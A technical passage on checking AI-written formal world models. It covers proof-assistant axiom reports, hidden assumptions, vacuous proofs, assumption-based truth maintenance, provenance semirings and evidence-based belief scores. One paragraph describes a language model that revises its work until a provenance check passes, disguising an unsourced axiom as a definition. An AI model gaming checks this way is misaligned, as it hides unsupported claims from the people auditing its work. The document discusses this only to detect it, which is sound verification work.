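The corridor's six assumptions have 64 subsets. Suppose the search first finds that {e, f} proves the claim. Every set containing both e and f must also prove it, so those sets are now settled. The search next tries a large unsettled set, such as {a, b, c, d, e}. This set also proves the claim, and the search shrinks it to {a, b, c, d}, which settles every set containing those four assumptions.

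Any set still unsettled lacks at least one of a, b, c and d and at least one of e and f. The largest such sets lack exactly one from each group, and there are 4 × 2 = 8 of them. All eight fail to prove the claim, so all their subsets fail too. There are therefore exactly two minimal cores.

Larger models can have too many minimal cores to list. If a claim needs 20 facts and either of two assumptions can support each fact, those 40 assumptions produce 2²⁰ minimal cores, more than a million. This is one reason to store the alternatives in a compact algebraic form.

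### Axiom and oracle reports

Lean has a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. According to the *Axioms* chapter of the Lean reference manual, the command follows the theorem back through every result it uses. Other proof tools have similar commands, but they do not all cover the same things.

| Tool and command | What it lists | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
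| Lean: `#print axioms` | Axioms behind a theorem, including the marker for an unfinished proof | Claims written as definitions or as conditions of the theorem |
| Rocq: `Print Assumptions` | Axioms, parameters and variables behind a theorem, and some disabled safety checks | Claims written as definitions |
| Isabelle: `thm_oracles` | Results that Isabelle accepted without proving them itself | Axioms and definitions |
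| Dafny: `dafny audit` | Places in a program that limit what its verification establishes, such as unproved assumptions | Whether a particular proof uses them |

Three axioms (`propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`) are a standard part of Lean's logic, and many theorems depend on them. According to Lean's guide to validating proofs, a theorem that uses a custom axiom is valid only relative to that axiom. A world-model project could give each custom axiom the same name as its provenance record, so that readers can look it up. It could also use Lean's `#guard_msgs` command to stop the build whenever the list of axioms a theorem depends on changes, for instance after a library update.

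An *oracle* in Isabelle is an outside source, such as another automated prover, whose results Isabelle accepts without checking them. Isabelle also records an oracle when an author skips a proof with the command `sorry`. Makarius (2019) announced in *oracle/thm dependencies for class instantiations* that Isabelle now accurately recorded which theorems depend on oracles, completing work begun in the 1990s. Previously, a theorem could rely on a skipped proof about a type class (a group of types with shared properties) without being marked as depending on an oracle. The more accurate tracking slowed Isabelle by 2 to 10 per cent.

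These commands describe only the proof at hand, unlike a search for all minimal cores. Lean will list e and f if a language model proves the corridor claim through the interlock, or a, b, c and d if the model uses the brakes. The list may also include an axiom that the proof mentions but does not need.

The commands may themselves contain mistakes. A contributor to Lean's Zulip Chat Archive (2025) argued that an independent checking tool should not rely on `#print axioms`, because it is user-interface code with possible bugs. The guide to validating proofs puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones. For high-risk cases it recommends `comparator`, which builds the proof in isolation, checks it again and confirms that it proves the statement in a trusted file. A person still has to check that the trusted file contains the right statement.

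### Assumptions hidden in definitions

Suppose a language model writes the corridor distance in Lean as a definition, in centimetres:

```lean
def minDistance : Nat := 100

theorem stops_in_time : 60 < minDistance := by decide

#print axioms stops_in_time
-- Result: no axioms
```

The theorem is that the robot's stopping distance, 60 cm, is less than the smallest distance at which anybody appears. Lean accepts the proof and lists no axioms, although the result depends on an unsourced guess about the corridor. The empty list is logically correct, because the guess is written as a definition, `minDistance` = 100, and a definition can't be false. But an engineer who reads the name `minDistance` will take 100 as a fact about the building.

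The alternative is to leave the distance open and state the claim about it as an axiom:

```lean
axiom minDistance : Nat
axiom b : 100 ≤ minDistance

theorem stops_in_time : 60 < minDistance :=
  Nat.lt_of_lt_of_le (by decide) b

#print axioms stops_in_time
-- Result: b and minDistance
```

Now b appears in the list, and an auditor can look up its record. The modelling rule is to use definitions only for the meaning of terms, and to write each claim about the world as an axiom of its own with its own provenance record. The definition of "hit" can stay as it is, but a definition that contains a measured or estimated quantity should be an axiom. (The 60 in this example is shorthand for a calculation from a, c and d, and a full model would state those as axioms too.)

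A project has to enforce the rule, particularly if it rejects proofs that use unsourced axioms. A language model that keeps revising its work until the check passes could turn such an axiom into a definition, which the check would miss. A simple program can search the definitions for numbers and send any it finds to a reviewer. Rocq also has a broader command, `Print All Dependencies`, which lists the constants a theorem depends on as well as its assumptions. The list would include the new definition, but it would be long and would also contain ordinary mathematical definitions.

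Claims can also be missing from the list because they are written as conditions of a theorem. In an extreme example from the Zulip Chat Archive (2022), a theorem with the condition 1 = 2 proves that 3 = 4, and `#print axioms` lists nothing. These conditions are visible in the theorem's statement, so a project that prefers conditions to axioms can collect them from there and attach the same records to them.

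### Vacuous proofs

If two assumptions contradict each other, every claim follows from them, including false ones. A proof that succeeds for this reason is *vacuous*. The Lean manual gives an example in which Lean accepts a proof that 2 = 5 from a false axiom. Lean cannot check whether new axioms are consistent, so a separate check for contradictions becomes more important when claims are moved out of definitions and into axioms.

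Suppose a language model adds assumption g, that somebody steps out 0.4 m ahead of the robot at least once a day. This contradicts b, under which nobody first appears closer than 1.0 m. Because contradictory assumptions imply every statement, the set {b, g} proves both that the robot never hits anyone and that it sometimes does.

A core can show that the assumptions are inconsistent. {b, g} is a strange basis for a claim about collisions because it contains nothing about brakes, speed or an interlock. The solver's own core is clearer evidence because it omits the negated claim, which means b and g contradict each other without it. Whenever an unsatisfiable core omits the negated claim, the assumptions are inconsistent.

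The core might also miss a contradiction. If g is added at the end of the list, brute force in the order a to g still returns {e, f}, which doesn't reveal that b and g conflict. A verifier should therefore also use the solver to check whether all the assumptions can be true together, without the claim. If they can't, the resulting core identifies assumptions that conflict. Otherwise, the solver can usually produce a concrete situation that satisfies them all. Somebody should review that situation, because an empty corridor satisfies b, e and f without testing whether they are compatible when a person walks in.

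Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, can get a list from its solver of the parts of the program that a successful proof used, including function definitions. One option warns when a proof relied on contradictory assumptions, and another warns about assumptions that no proof needed. Someone writing a proof by contradiction can mark the deliberate contradiction to silence the first warning.

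Even when the assumptions are consistent, a proof can be empty because the claim has a condition that never occurs. Ghassabani and colleagues had seen several properties that were weaker than intended, especially when the condition used a variable that the model calculated. Suppose the corridor claim is "whenever a person first appears closer than 1.0 m, the robot stops before reaching them". Under b, nobody first appears that close, so the claim is true and {b} is a minimal core. The proof uses only the distance that the language model made up, so even a robot without brakes would satisfy the claim.

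## Keeping track of every way a claim can be derived

The corridor claim, that the robot never hits a person, has two minimal cores: {a, b, c, d} through the brakes and {e, f} through the interlock. A verifier can store every known derivation with the claim and update the list as new proofs come in, so that it doesn't have to search for these cores again if somebody questions b, the distance that a language model wrote without a source. AI researchers worked out how to do this in the 1980s, for programs that reason from several conflicting guesses at once. Database researchers developed an algebraic version about twenty years later.

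### Labels and nogoods

One of Johan de Kleer's early programs looked for faults in electronic circuits. It assumed that every component worked, predicted how the circuit should behave and compared the predictions with measurements. When the two disagreed, at least one assumption behind the prediction had to be false. The program therefore had to track which assumptions each prediction relied on and keep contradictory predictions side by side. Truth maintenance systems (TMSs) record what each conclusion depends on, but those available then could hold only one consistent set of beliefs at a time.

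De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, removed that restriction. In his design, a separate problem solver draws the inferences and reports each one as a *justification*, meaning that certain statements together imply another. From the justifications, the system works out a *label* for every statement, which lists sets of assumptions that imply it. Each label has four properties:

- *Sound*: the statement follows from every set in the label.
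- *Consistent*: no set in the label leads to a contradiction.
- *Complete*: every consistent set that implies the statement contains at least one of the sets in the label.
- *Minimal*: no set in the label contains another.

The label of the corridor claim is {{a, b, c, d}, {e, f}}. To check whether the claim still holds without b, a verifier looks for a set in the label that does not include b. It finds {e, f}, so it needs no new proof.

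The label is complete and minimal only relative to the justifications that the system has received. If the solver has found only the braking proof, the label is {{a, b, c, d}}. If that proof includes an unneeded assumption about the corridor's length, the assumption stays in the label. A search for minimal cores can correct both faults before the verifier stores the result.

A set of assumptions that leads to a contradiction is a *nogood*. De Kleer's system keeps a list of nogoods and removes from every label any set that contains one. If the model includes assumption g (somebody steps out 0.4 m ahead of the robot at least once a day), which contradicts b, the system stores {b, g} as a nogood and goes on using everything that does not depend on both. The claim keeps its two derivations, but the verifier has to give up either b or g, and the nogood does not show which of them is false. If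 the verifier gives up b, only the derivation from {e, f} remains.

An actual collision would contradict the claim and make both {a, b, c, d} and {e, f} nogoods. At least one assumption in each set would have to be false, so investigators would know which assumptions to check.

Labels can also show when new evidence makes a guess unnecessary. The braking proof needs only the weaker statement that nobody first appears within 0.60 m. Suppose site trials support a new assumption h, that nobody first appears closer than 0.7 m. The weaker statement then has the label {{b}, {h}}, and the braking derivation has two versions, {a, b, c, d} and {a, c, d, h}, the second of which doesn't need the language model's figure.

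Inference steps can be wrong too, and a language model may have written some of them. De Kleer advises against deleting a faulty step. If the step had produced a nogood, the system would have to withdraw that nogood, restore the more specific nogoods it had replaced and perhaps revise every label. He recommends adding an extra assumption, in effect "this step is sound", to any step that might later be withdrawn, and declaring that assumption a nogood if the step turns out to be wrong. A world-model project could do this for every rule that a language model writes. The extra assumption would then appear in the label of each claim that relies on the rule.

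### How labels combine

When two statements together imply a third, the system merges each set in one statement's label with each set in the other's. It then drops any merged set that contains a nogood or another merged set. In de Kleer's example, x + y = 1 and x = 1 imply y = 0. His assumptions, A through E, are unrelated to the corridor's. The label of x + y = 1 is {{A, B}, {B, C, D}}, the label of x = 1 is {{A, C}, {D, E}}, and {A, B, E} is a nogood.

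| From x + y = 1 | From x = 1 | Merged set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | {A, C} | {A, B, C} | Keep |
| {A, B} | {D, E} | {A, B, D, E} | Drop: contains the nogood {A, B, E} |
| {B, C, D} | {A, C} | {A, B, C, D} | Drop: contains {A, B, C} |
| {B, C, D} | {D, E} | {B, C, D, E} | Keep |

The label of y = 0 is therefore {{A, B, C}, {B, C, D, E}}.

Merging a label of m sets with a label of k sets can produce up to m × k sets, so labels can grow exponentially as statements build on one another. Joining ten statements with three sets each can give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sets. With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible sets, but de Kleer considered his system practical even for 1,000 assumptions. It stores only the minimal sets, and small nogoods often rule out most of the larger combinations. He also thought it was hard to construct a problem that would force the system to consider every set.

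That is less reassuring for safety claims, because redundancy makes labels long. If a claim holds whenever any 10 of 20 sensors work, its label contains all 184,756 groups of ten.

### Adding and multiplying

The algebraic version comes from *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007). Database researchers already had separate methods for tracking uncertain rows, calculating probabilities, counting duplicates and listing the rows behind an answer. Green and colleagues noticed that all four combine their annotations in the same way. Each method multiplies the annotations of two rows when an answer needs both, and adds the annotations of two routes when either one leads to the answer.

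Each method defines its own addition and multiplication, but the values and operations must form a *commutative semiring*. This means that order and grouping do not matter in either operation, multiplication distributes over addition, adding 0 or multiplying by 1 changes nothing, and multiplying by 0 gives 0. A semiring does not need subtraction or division. Green and colleagues prove that the standard rules for rearranging queries hold for annotated rows exactly when the annotations form a commutative semiring.

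Their most general annotation is a polynomial with a variable for each row. In one of their examples, two answers both depend on rows r and s. A plain list of sources, {r, s}, is the same for both, but their polynomials differ:

2s² + rs and 2r² + rs

The first answer has three derivations, two that use s twice and one that uses r and s. If r turns out to be unreliable, the first answer can still be derived from s alone. The second can't, because every derivation of it uses r.

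For the corridor claim, let each letter stand for one assumption. The polynomial builds up in four steps:

| Statement | How it follows | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops within 0.60 m | From a, c and d together | acd |
| The robot stops before reaching anyone | From the line above together with b | abcd |
| The power cut stops the robot before anyone can reach it | From e and f together | ef |
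| The robot never hits anyone | From either of the two lines above | abcd + ef |

Each term in abcd + ef is one derivation, so the polynomial contains the same information as the claim's label. Polynomials generally record more than labels, because they count derivations and show how often each derivation uses an assumption. Applying the rules x·x = x and x + xy = x removes this extra detail and leaves the label's minimal sets, apart from the effect of nogoods.

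The extra detail can mislead. In *Semiring Provenance for First-Order Model Checking* (Grädel and Tannen, 2018), two logically equivalent formulas can have different numbers of derivations, since "φ or φ" can be derived in more ways than φ alone. If a language model stated the same rule twice, the count would double without any new evidence.

### Two ways to evaluate abcd + ef

A verifier can compute a polynomial once and then evaluate it in any commutative semiring. Green and colleagues prove that this gives the same result as doing the whole calculation in that semiring.

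To test what happens without b, let 1 mean available and 0 unavailable, with multiplication as "and" and addition as "or". The polynomial becomes:

(1 and 0 and 1 and 1) or (1 and 1) = 0 or 1 = 1

The claim can still be derived. If the interlock is also out of order, e becomes 0 as well, and so does the whole expression.

Ordered trust levels require a different semiring. Multiplying two levels gives the lower one, because a derivation is only as trustworthy as its least trusted assumption, and adding them gives the higher one, because a claim is as trustworthy as its most trusted derivation. Suppose the project uses four levels, *unsourced* < *stated* < *documented* < *tested*, plus a bottom level, 0, for anything unavailable. It rates a and f as tested, d as documented, c and e as stated (an engineer wrote them without giving evidence) and b as unsourced.

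- Braking, abcd: the lowest of tested, unsourced, stated and documented is *unsourced*.
- Interlock, ef: the lower of stated and tested is *stated*.
- The claim, abcd + ef: the higher of unsourced and stated is *stated*.

The claim's level depends on e, not on b. Testing the interlock would raise the claim to *tested*. An auditor who started with the AI-written assumption, b, would not raise the claim's level, because c would still limit the braking derivation to *stated*. But b would matter again if the interlock failed.

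Weakest-link evaluation is crude because it gives a derivation with one unsourced assumption the same level as a derivation with ten, and a second independent derivation of equal quality does not raise the claim's level. Numerical trust scores can capture these differences, though they need stronger justification. The project must also judge how to order the levels, and the algebra cannot determine whether a documented figure deserves more trust than an engineer's statement.

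### Keeping the polynomial short

A polynomial can have as many terms as a label has sets, or more, but nobody has to multiply it out. The claim with 20 facts and two possible supports for each has more than a million minimal cores, but as a product of brackets it needs only forty symbols:

(x₁ + y₁)(x₂ + y₂) … (x₂₀ + y₂₀)

To find the claim's trust level, a program picks the more trusted assumption in each bracket, then the least trusted of those 20. This takes 39 comparisons.

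Even with the short form, listing all the derivations means multiplying out the brackets. Choices that work within each bracket may also contradict one another, so finding a consistent combination can take a long search.

### Facts and their negations

Green and colleagues covered queries that depend on rows being present, but not on rows being absent. Safety claims often depend on absences, for example that no door opens near the robot's path. Grädel and Tannen extended the method to first-order logic, which includes "not", "for all" and "there exists". They applied it to model checking over a finite structure, meaning a finite set of objects and the facts about them.

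"There exists" is a sum over all objects, since one object that satisfies the condition is enough, and "for all" is a product, since every object must satisfy it. Negation has no operation of its own, so the method first rewrites the formula so that "not" applies only to individual facts, and then gives each fact p a second symbol, p̄, for its negation. The rule p·p̄ = 0 removes any derivation that uses both a fact and its negation.

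Suppose the corridor has two doors, and the claim is that no door is both near the robot's path and unlocked:

¬∃x (Near(x) ∧ Unlocked(x))

Moving the negation inward gives an equivalent formula, in which every door is either not near or not unlocked:

∀x (¬Near(x) ∨ ¬Unlocked(x))

Let n₁ stand for "door 1 is near the path" and u₁ for "door 1 is unlocked", with n̄₁ and ū₁ for their negations, and likewise for door 2. The polynomial is:

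(n̄₁ + ū₁)(n̄₂ + ū₂) = n̄₁n̄₂ + n̄₁ū₂ + ū₁n̄₂ + ū₁ū₂

These are the four ways the claim could be true. If door 1 is near but locked, and door 2 is unlocked but not near, then n̄₁ and ū₂ are 0 and only ū₁n̄₂ remains, so the claim depends on door 1 being locked and door 2 not being near. The opposite claim, that some door is both near and unlocked, has the polynomial n₁u₁ + n₂u₂. Multiplying the two polynomials gives 0, because every resulting term contains a fact and its negation.

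Many databases treat any fact they do not list as false. If a language model never mentions whether door 1 is unlocked, such a database treats the door as locked, and the omission supports the safety claim. With paired variables, the unstated assumption that door 1 is locked appears in the polynomial as ū₁, so a project can give it a provenance record. A third door that nobody listed would still go unnoticed, because the product would have no bracket for it.

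Negation also complicates deletions. Suppose builders move door 2 close to the path and lock it. The claim is still true because both doors are locked, but setting n̄₂ to 0 in the stored result, ū₁n̄₂, gives 0, which wrongly implies that the claim is false. The stored result no longer contains ū₁ū₂, the term that makes the claim true. Grädel and Tannen warn of this error and return to the full polynomial for each update.

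Deletion can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose both doors are near, door 1 is locked, and the only record that door 2 is unlocked comes from a language model. If a verifier quarantines that record by deleting it, the database will treat door 2 as locked, and the safety claim will become provable. The verifier should instead set both u₂ and ū₂ to 0. It can then prove neither the safety claim nor its negation, which is the right result when nobody has checked the lock.

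### Claims about systems that keep running

A first-order formula can describe the next encounter in the corridor, or the next ten, but "the robot never hits anyone" has to cover every encounter for as long as the robot runs. Let X be the claim that no encounter from now on ends in a hit. It is true if the next encounter is safe and X is still true afterwards:

X = (abcd + ef) · X

X appears on both sides, so a solution is a value that the right-hand side leaves unchanged. Such a value is called a *fixed point*, and there can be several. Starting from X = 0 and applying the equation repeatedly gives 0 every time, so 0 is the *least* fixed point. The least fixed point suits claims such as "the robot can reach its charger", whose derivations must end. The derivation of a safety claim has no last step, so safety claims need the *greatest* fixed point, found by starting at the highest value and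 lowering it only as far as the equation requires.

De Kleer's system in effect computes least fixed points. If p justifies q and q justifies p, with no other support, both have empty labels. This is a sensible defence against two documents that cite only each other, but it also prevents the system from establishing a safety claim through circular justifications. A tool has to prove the claim by induction first, then report the finished proof as a justification.

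Dannert, Grädel and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Absorptive Polynomials and Provenance Semantics for Fixed-Point Logic*, worked out which semirings suit greatest fixed points. The earlier method for recursive database queries guarantees limits for rising sequences of values, but a greatest fixed point needs limits for falling ones. Dannert and colleagues therefore require semirings to be *fully continuous*, so that both kinds of sequence have limits that addition and multiplication respect. The semirings must also be *absorptive*, meaning that x + xy = x, so a derivation adds nothing if it uses everything another derivation uses and more. The highest value in an absorptive semiring is 1, so the calculation of a greatest fixed point starts there.

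The corridor equation shows how the choice affects the answer:

| Semiring | Greatest fixed point of X = (abcd + ef) · X |
|---|---|
| True or false | True, if either derivation is available |
| Weakest link | *Stated*, the same as for one encounter |
| Multiplied confidence, with 0.99 per encounter | 0, because 0.99ⁿ shrinks towards 0 |
| Counting derivations, with infinity allowed | Infinity, whether each encounter has one derivation or fifty |
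| Generalised absorptive polynomials | (abcd)^∞ + (ef)^∞ |

Counting derivations fails because its semiring is not absorptive. Multiplying confidence values meets both conditions but still gives 0, the value of a false claim, even if the safety claim is true. To rule this out, Dannert and colleagues also require that a falling sequence of non-zero values never has 0 as its limit.

Their generalised absorptive polynomials meet all three conditions and allow infinite exponents. After two encounters, the expansion includes a mixed term, abcdef, in which the brakes prevent one collision and the interlock prevents the other. Over infinitely many encounters, every term uses at least one of the two derivations infinitely often. Absorption then removes the mixed terms, and the answer again contains only the brakes and the interlock.

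Some requirements combine both kinds of fixed point. "The robot returns to its charger again and again" needs a least fixed point for each return, inside a greatest one for the endless repetition. Grädel, Lücking and Naaf (2021), in *Semiring Provenance for Büchi Games*, study this case as a game between a system and its environment. They prove that the polynomial describes every winning strategy that has no redundant moves. An analyst can use it to see whether the system still wins without a particular move, or what minimal changes would turn a losing game into a winning one. When moves carry weights, the method is less suited to finding the winning strategy with the lowest weight, which Grädel and colleagues regard as a general limit of the method.

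### What researchers have built

The working software is mostly for databases. Green and colleagues developed their theory with ORCHESTRA in mind, a system for sharing data between independent databases. Its users can set conditions on which data to trust based on provenance, which also helps the system carry deletions through to results derived from the deleted data. Grädel and Tannen cite ORCHESTRA and a second system, Propolis, as successful implementations.

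Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic (2018) later presented, in *PUG*, what they describe as the first practical approach to explaining both present and missing answers for queries with negation. Their software translates requests for explanations into SQL, the standard database language, so an ordinary database can answer them. In one example, the query finds pairs of cities connected by train with exactly one change but not directly. New York to Seattle qualifies through Washington DC or Chicago, and both derivations also depend on there being no direct train. Seattle to New York does not qualify, and the explanation shows why each of the four cities in the database fails as an intermediate stop.

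Explaining why an answer is missing can take a lot of computation, because the software has to account for every way the query could have produced it. Choosing three intermediate stops from 1,000 cities, for example, gives a billion combinations. Lee and colleagues reduce the work by leaving out derivations that are irrelevant to the user's question. A similar tool for proofs could show that the corridor claim fails because the braking derivation lacks b and the interlock derivation lacks e.

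PUG does not support recursive queries, so it cannot handle claims about systems that run indefinitely. Lee and colleagues mention another representation, which stores shared parts of a polynomial only once and supports recursion but not negation. Many safety proofs need both recursion and negation. The fixed-point theory covers both, but in 2019 Dannert and colleagues described the impact of semiring provenance outside databases as "very limited", and they still hoped to extend it to verification.

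None of these works applied its method to a world model written by an AI system. Doing so would require a verifier that reports every derivation it finds, or a model small enough to check as a finite structure. The corridor's distances and speeds are continuous, so the modeller would have to turn them into separate facts, such as "nobody first appears within 0.60 m", or use another tool to do the arithmetic and pass on the result with the assumptions it used.

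## Weighting assumptions by origin and evidence

Ordered trust levels show that a tested figure deserves more trust than a documented one, but not how much more. Numerical weights could show the difference, if somebody can justify the numbers. Researchers in biology have made a detailed attempt to justify them by manually checking samples of the formal statements that software extracted from papers.

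### How INDRA collects its evidence

In *Automated assembly of molecular mechanisms at scale*, Bachman, Gyori and Sorger (2023) used the INDRA system (Integrated Network and Dynamical Reasoning Assembler) to collect what 567,507 articles report about human proteins. Six text-reading programs, none of them a large language model, turned sentences into statements such as "MAP2K1 phosphorylates MAPK1", meaning one protein attaches a phosphate group to another. The programs produced about 5.9 million statements, and curated databases supplied another 730,000.

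INDRA then removed hypotheses from this material, such as sentences that begin "we tested whether", and resolved ambiguous names like "ER", which can stand for a hormone receptor, a part of the cell or an emergency room. Finally, it merged duplicates, which left about 900,000 unique statements. Each statement has a list of its evidence, with the original sentence or database entry and the publication it came from.

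The evidence is spread very unevenly. One statement, "TP53 binds MDM2", has 2,494 pieces of evidence, and 82 statements have more than a thousand each, but 63 per cent of all statements rest on a single sentence or database entry. A weighting scheme for a large world model would probably have to handle the same pattern, with most components resting on one source or none.

### From counts to a belief score

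INDRA gives each statement a belief score, which estimates the probability that the software read at least one of the supporting passages correctly. The score does not estimate whether the experiment in the paper was sound. For assumption d in the corridor model, the robot's reaction time, an equivalent score would estimate the probability that the datasheet really gives 200 milliseconds.

The default formula for one reading program has two error rates. The systematic rate s is the share of statements that the program gets wrong however many sentences it reads. The random rate r is the chance of misreading any one sentence about the remaining statements. With n supporting sentences, which Bachman and colleagues call mentions, the score is:

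belief = 1 − [s + (1 − s)rⁿ]

If a second program also supports the statement, INDRA multiplies the two programs' error terms (the parts in square brackets) and subtracts the product from 1. With invented rates of s = 0.05 and r = 0.3 for both programs, the scores are:

| Evidence | Belief score |
|---|---|
| One program, one mention | 0.665 |
| One program, two mentions | 0.865 |
| One program, ten mentions | 0.950 |
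| Two programs, one mention each | 0.888 |
| Two programs, ten mentions each | 0.998 |

More mentions from one program can never raise the score above 1 − s, here 0.95. The formula includes the systematic rate, s, because repetition does not remove certain errors. For example, a program called Sparser found ten mentions of "MAOA binds MAOB" in ten publications, all of them wrong because it had misclassified a statistical association between the two as physical binding.

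To estimate the rates, two of the authors, both biomedical researchers, read the source sentences for a sample of statements with one to ten mentions. They counted a statement as correct if the software read at least one mention correctly. The full set has 1,800 statements and 5,709 different mentions, although one passage in the methods gives 1,689 and 5,386. Bachman and colleagues fitted the formula to the fully checked statements with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which tries many combinations of rates and favours those that make the observed results more probable.

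INDRA's formula was compared with two alternatives. A binomial model includes only random errors, so its score approaches 1 as mentions accumulate. A beta-binomial model lets the error rate vary from one statement to another. For Reach, the program with the most checked statements, the misfit (the negative logarithm of the likelihood, where lower is better) was 375.4 for the binomial model, 260.2 for the beta-binomial and 259.5 for INDRA's formula. The last two were also nearly equal for the other two programs. The beta-binomial model better predicted how many mentions of a statement would be correct, because a statement's mentions tend to be all correct or all incorrect.

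In the hand-checked sample, accuracy also differed between programs. Of the 119 fully checked statements with a single Reach mention, 57 (48 per cent) were correct. For RLIMS-P, which looks only for phosphorylation, the figure was 87 of 109 (80 per cent), so a single weight for all machine-read statements would have been wrong for both programs.

### Overlap between readers, and calibration

Only 19 per cent of the statements had support from two or more reading programs. When only Reach supported a statement, a second mention made it more likely to be correct, but further mentions made little difference. When other programs had also found the statement, accuracy kept rising with the number of mentions.

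INDRA's formula treats the programs as independent, and Bachman and colleagues acknowledge that they are not. Four programs read "TPP1" as the gene of that name when the text used it as an alias for another gene. Three extracted a phosphorylation from a sentence stating that researchers had *not* found it. The rise from 0.950 to 0.998 in the table above depends entirely on independence, so shared mistakes like these would make the higher score unjustified.

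With enough checked examples, a machine-learning model can use more clues than the formula does. Bachman and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on features such as the type of statement, the length of the sentences and the number of separate papers. It ranked statements better than the formula did, and improved again when evidence for a specific statement also counted towards the more general statements it implies. The same rule makes sense in the corridor example, where evidence for b also supports the weaker bound of 0.60 m that the braking proof needs. A project should therefore score the weaker bound, since it is at least as likely to be true as the one the language model wrote.

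Bachman and colleagues interpret the random forest's scores as calibrated probabilities, which would mean about 80 per cent of statements scored 0.8 are correct. They compared the scores with BioGRID, a database of protein interactions that experts compile from the literature. About 26,000 of INDRA's interactions were already in BioGRID and about 101,000 were not. The share in BioGRID rose with the belief score but stayed below it throughout, as one would expect if BioGRID is reliable but incomplete.

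That is weaker than a direct test of calibration. If half the statements scored 0.8 were in BioGRID, anywhere from half to all of the statements with that score could be correct. The training sample was also unrepresentative, because statements supported by only one reading program made up 35 per cent of it but 81 per cent of the whole collection. The scores are a good guide to which statements to trust more, but there is weaker evidence that four out of five statements scored 0.8 are correct.

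### Language models as readers

Newer tools use language models to read papers. *textToKnowledgeGraph* (James, Churas and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to extract interactions from papers and keeps the supporting sentence with each one. It extracted 67 statements from a set of passages, while INDRA extracted 27 from the same set. Five reviewers examined the 67 statements, and 62.8 per cent of their individual verdicts were "correct" or "correct but could be more precise". Forty per cent of the statements received approval from at least four reviewers. Some of the errors came from the separate tool that identifies gene names, so the language model's error rate is unclear. *textToKnowledgeGraph* does not attach belief scores to the statements.

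*PlantConnectome* uses GPT models to extract over 4.7 million relationships from more than 71,000 articles on plants. The models also record what each relationship is based on, such as a particular laboratory assay. These records help with weighting by evidence, but they are also a language model's interpretation of the articles, so their error rate needs to be measured separately.

A language model can also check an existing statement against a document, rather than extract new statements from it. In *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024), Llama 3 models did this for 3,438 biomedical statements, with an average precision of 88 per cent and a recall of 44 per cent. On average, 12 per cent of the confirmations were wrong, which the paper gives as a reason to keep people involved. Low recall matters less where several documents could support the same statement,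 but a statement about a corridor may have only one floor plan to support it.

A project could treat each language model as another reader and measure its error rates. INDRA's *Belief Engine API* describes a scorer that starts from counts of correct and incorrect results for each source and updates its estimate of that source's reliability as new counts arrive. If engineers checked 20 unsourced distances from the language model that wrote b and found 12 to be true, that record would support a score of about 0.6 for b. With only 20 cases, though, the usual 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from about 0.36 to 0.81.

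### Whether machine origin predicts error

Some schemes assume that the type of evidence behind an assumption indicates how reliable it is. The Gene Ontology Annotation Quality score, which *Re-Annotation Is an Essential Step in Systems Biology Modeling* uses, ranks the types of evidence behind gene annotations and gives automatic annotations less credit than experimental ones. Two older studies tested how reliable such annotations are, and their results seem at first to disagree.

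*Quality of Computationally Inferred Gene Ontology Annotations* (Škunca, Altenhoff and Dessimoz, 2012) uses later experiments to judge earlier electronic annotations. It compares the January 2008 release of a large annotation database, covering 12 well-studied species, with the January 2011 release. It counts an electronic annotation as confirmed if a new experimental annotation supported it, and as rejected if a new experiment contradicted it or the database had dropped it. Reliability is the number confirmed divided by the number confirmed or rejected.

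Mean reliability was 0.52 for electronic annotations and 0.33 for annotations that curators had made from evidence other than experiments. Much of the curators' low score came from one category, reviewed computational analyses, which lost many mouse annotations after doubts arose about some papers. Without that category, the reliability of the curators' annotations was 0.58, slightly above that of the electronic ones.

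The electronic sources varied widely in reliability. Annotations that software translated from enzyme classification numbers or terms for places in the cell were the most reliable, while those inferred by comparing genomes were the least. Škunca and colleagues therefore recommended splitting the single code for electronic annotations into several.

Their measure has weaknesses. Databases record few negative results, which inflates the reliability score, and counting every removal as an error may deflate it. One source scored badly partly because its managers had adopted a more cautious policy and withdrawn many predictions. The measure also excluded annotations that stayed in the database without any experiment confirming or contradicting them. The figure of 0.52 therefore does not mean that 52 per cent of all electronic annotations were true.

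In *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009) obtained much worse results for automatic methods. They chose 37 enzyme families with extensive experimental information, drawn from six superfamilies, which are groups of related enzymes that can catalyse different reactions. They then checked whether each of 7,255 sequences from four databases belonged to the family named in its annotation. To pass, a sequence had to match the patterns of its superfamily and family, contain the parts needed for the reaction, and score highly enough against a statistical model of the family.

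In the three databases that relied mainly on automatic annotation, average error rates ranged from about 5 to 63 per cent, depending on the superfamily. In Swiss-Prot, which curators maintain by hand, they were close to zero for most families. The method had correctly classified 26 of the 27 sequences that other researchers later characterised in experiments. A laboratory study of another enzyme class, *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, tested 122 representative sequences and inferred that at least 78 per cent of the class might be mislabelled.

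Schnoes and colleagues found that 85 per cent of the errors in the largest database were overpredictions, where the annotation named a particular function but the evidence supported only membership of a superfamily. A language model makes a similar error when it turns "narrow corridor" into a distance of 1.0 m. Errors also seemed to spread by copying. In one case, 11 sequences very similar to a mislabelled one had the same wrong label. Almost none of the sequences submitted in 1993 had wrong labels, compared with about 40 per cent of those submitted in 2005.

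The two studies differ mainly in their comparison groups. Škunca and colleagues compared software with curators working without direct experimental evidence, and found little difference. Schnoes and colleagues compared automatic databases with Swiss-Prot, which concentrates on the proteins scientists know most about. Swiss-Prot's advantage may come as much from this better evidence as from its human curators. The families in the 2009 study were also harder than average to annotate, because close relatives catalyse different reactions. Together, the results suggest that machine origin is a poor predictor of error, and that the particular method and the evidence behind it are much better predictors. Neither study included a language model, so neither provides an error rate for b.

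### Origin or validation status

Weighting by origin is most useful before anyone has run a test, and most components in a newly written model are untested. A verifier still has to decide how much to trust them, and past error rates for the same source and process are better than nothing. *INDRA* (2026), an unrelated tool with the same name that searches industry archives, applies this idea to language models. A fixed script tags any claim it cannot find in the supplied documents, because language models are more likely to invent quotations when working from memory. A narrow origin category such as "not in any document supplied" is far more informative than "AI-generated".

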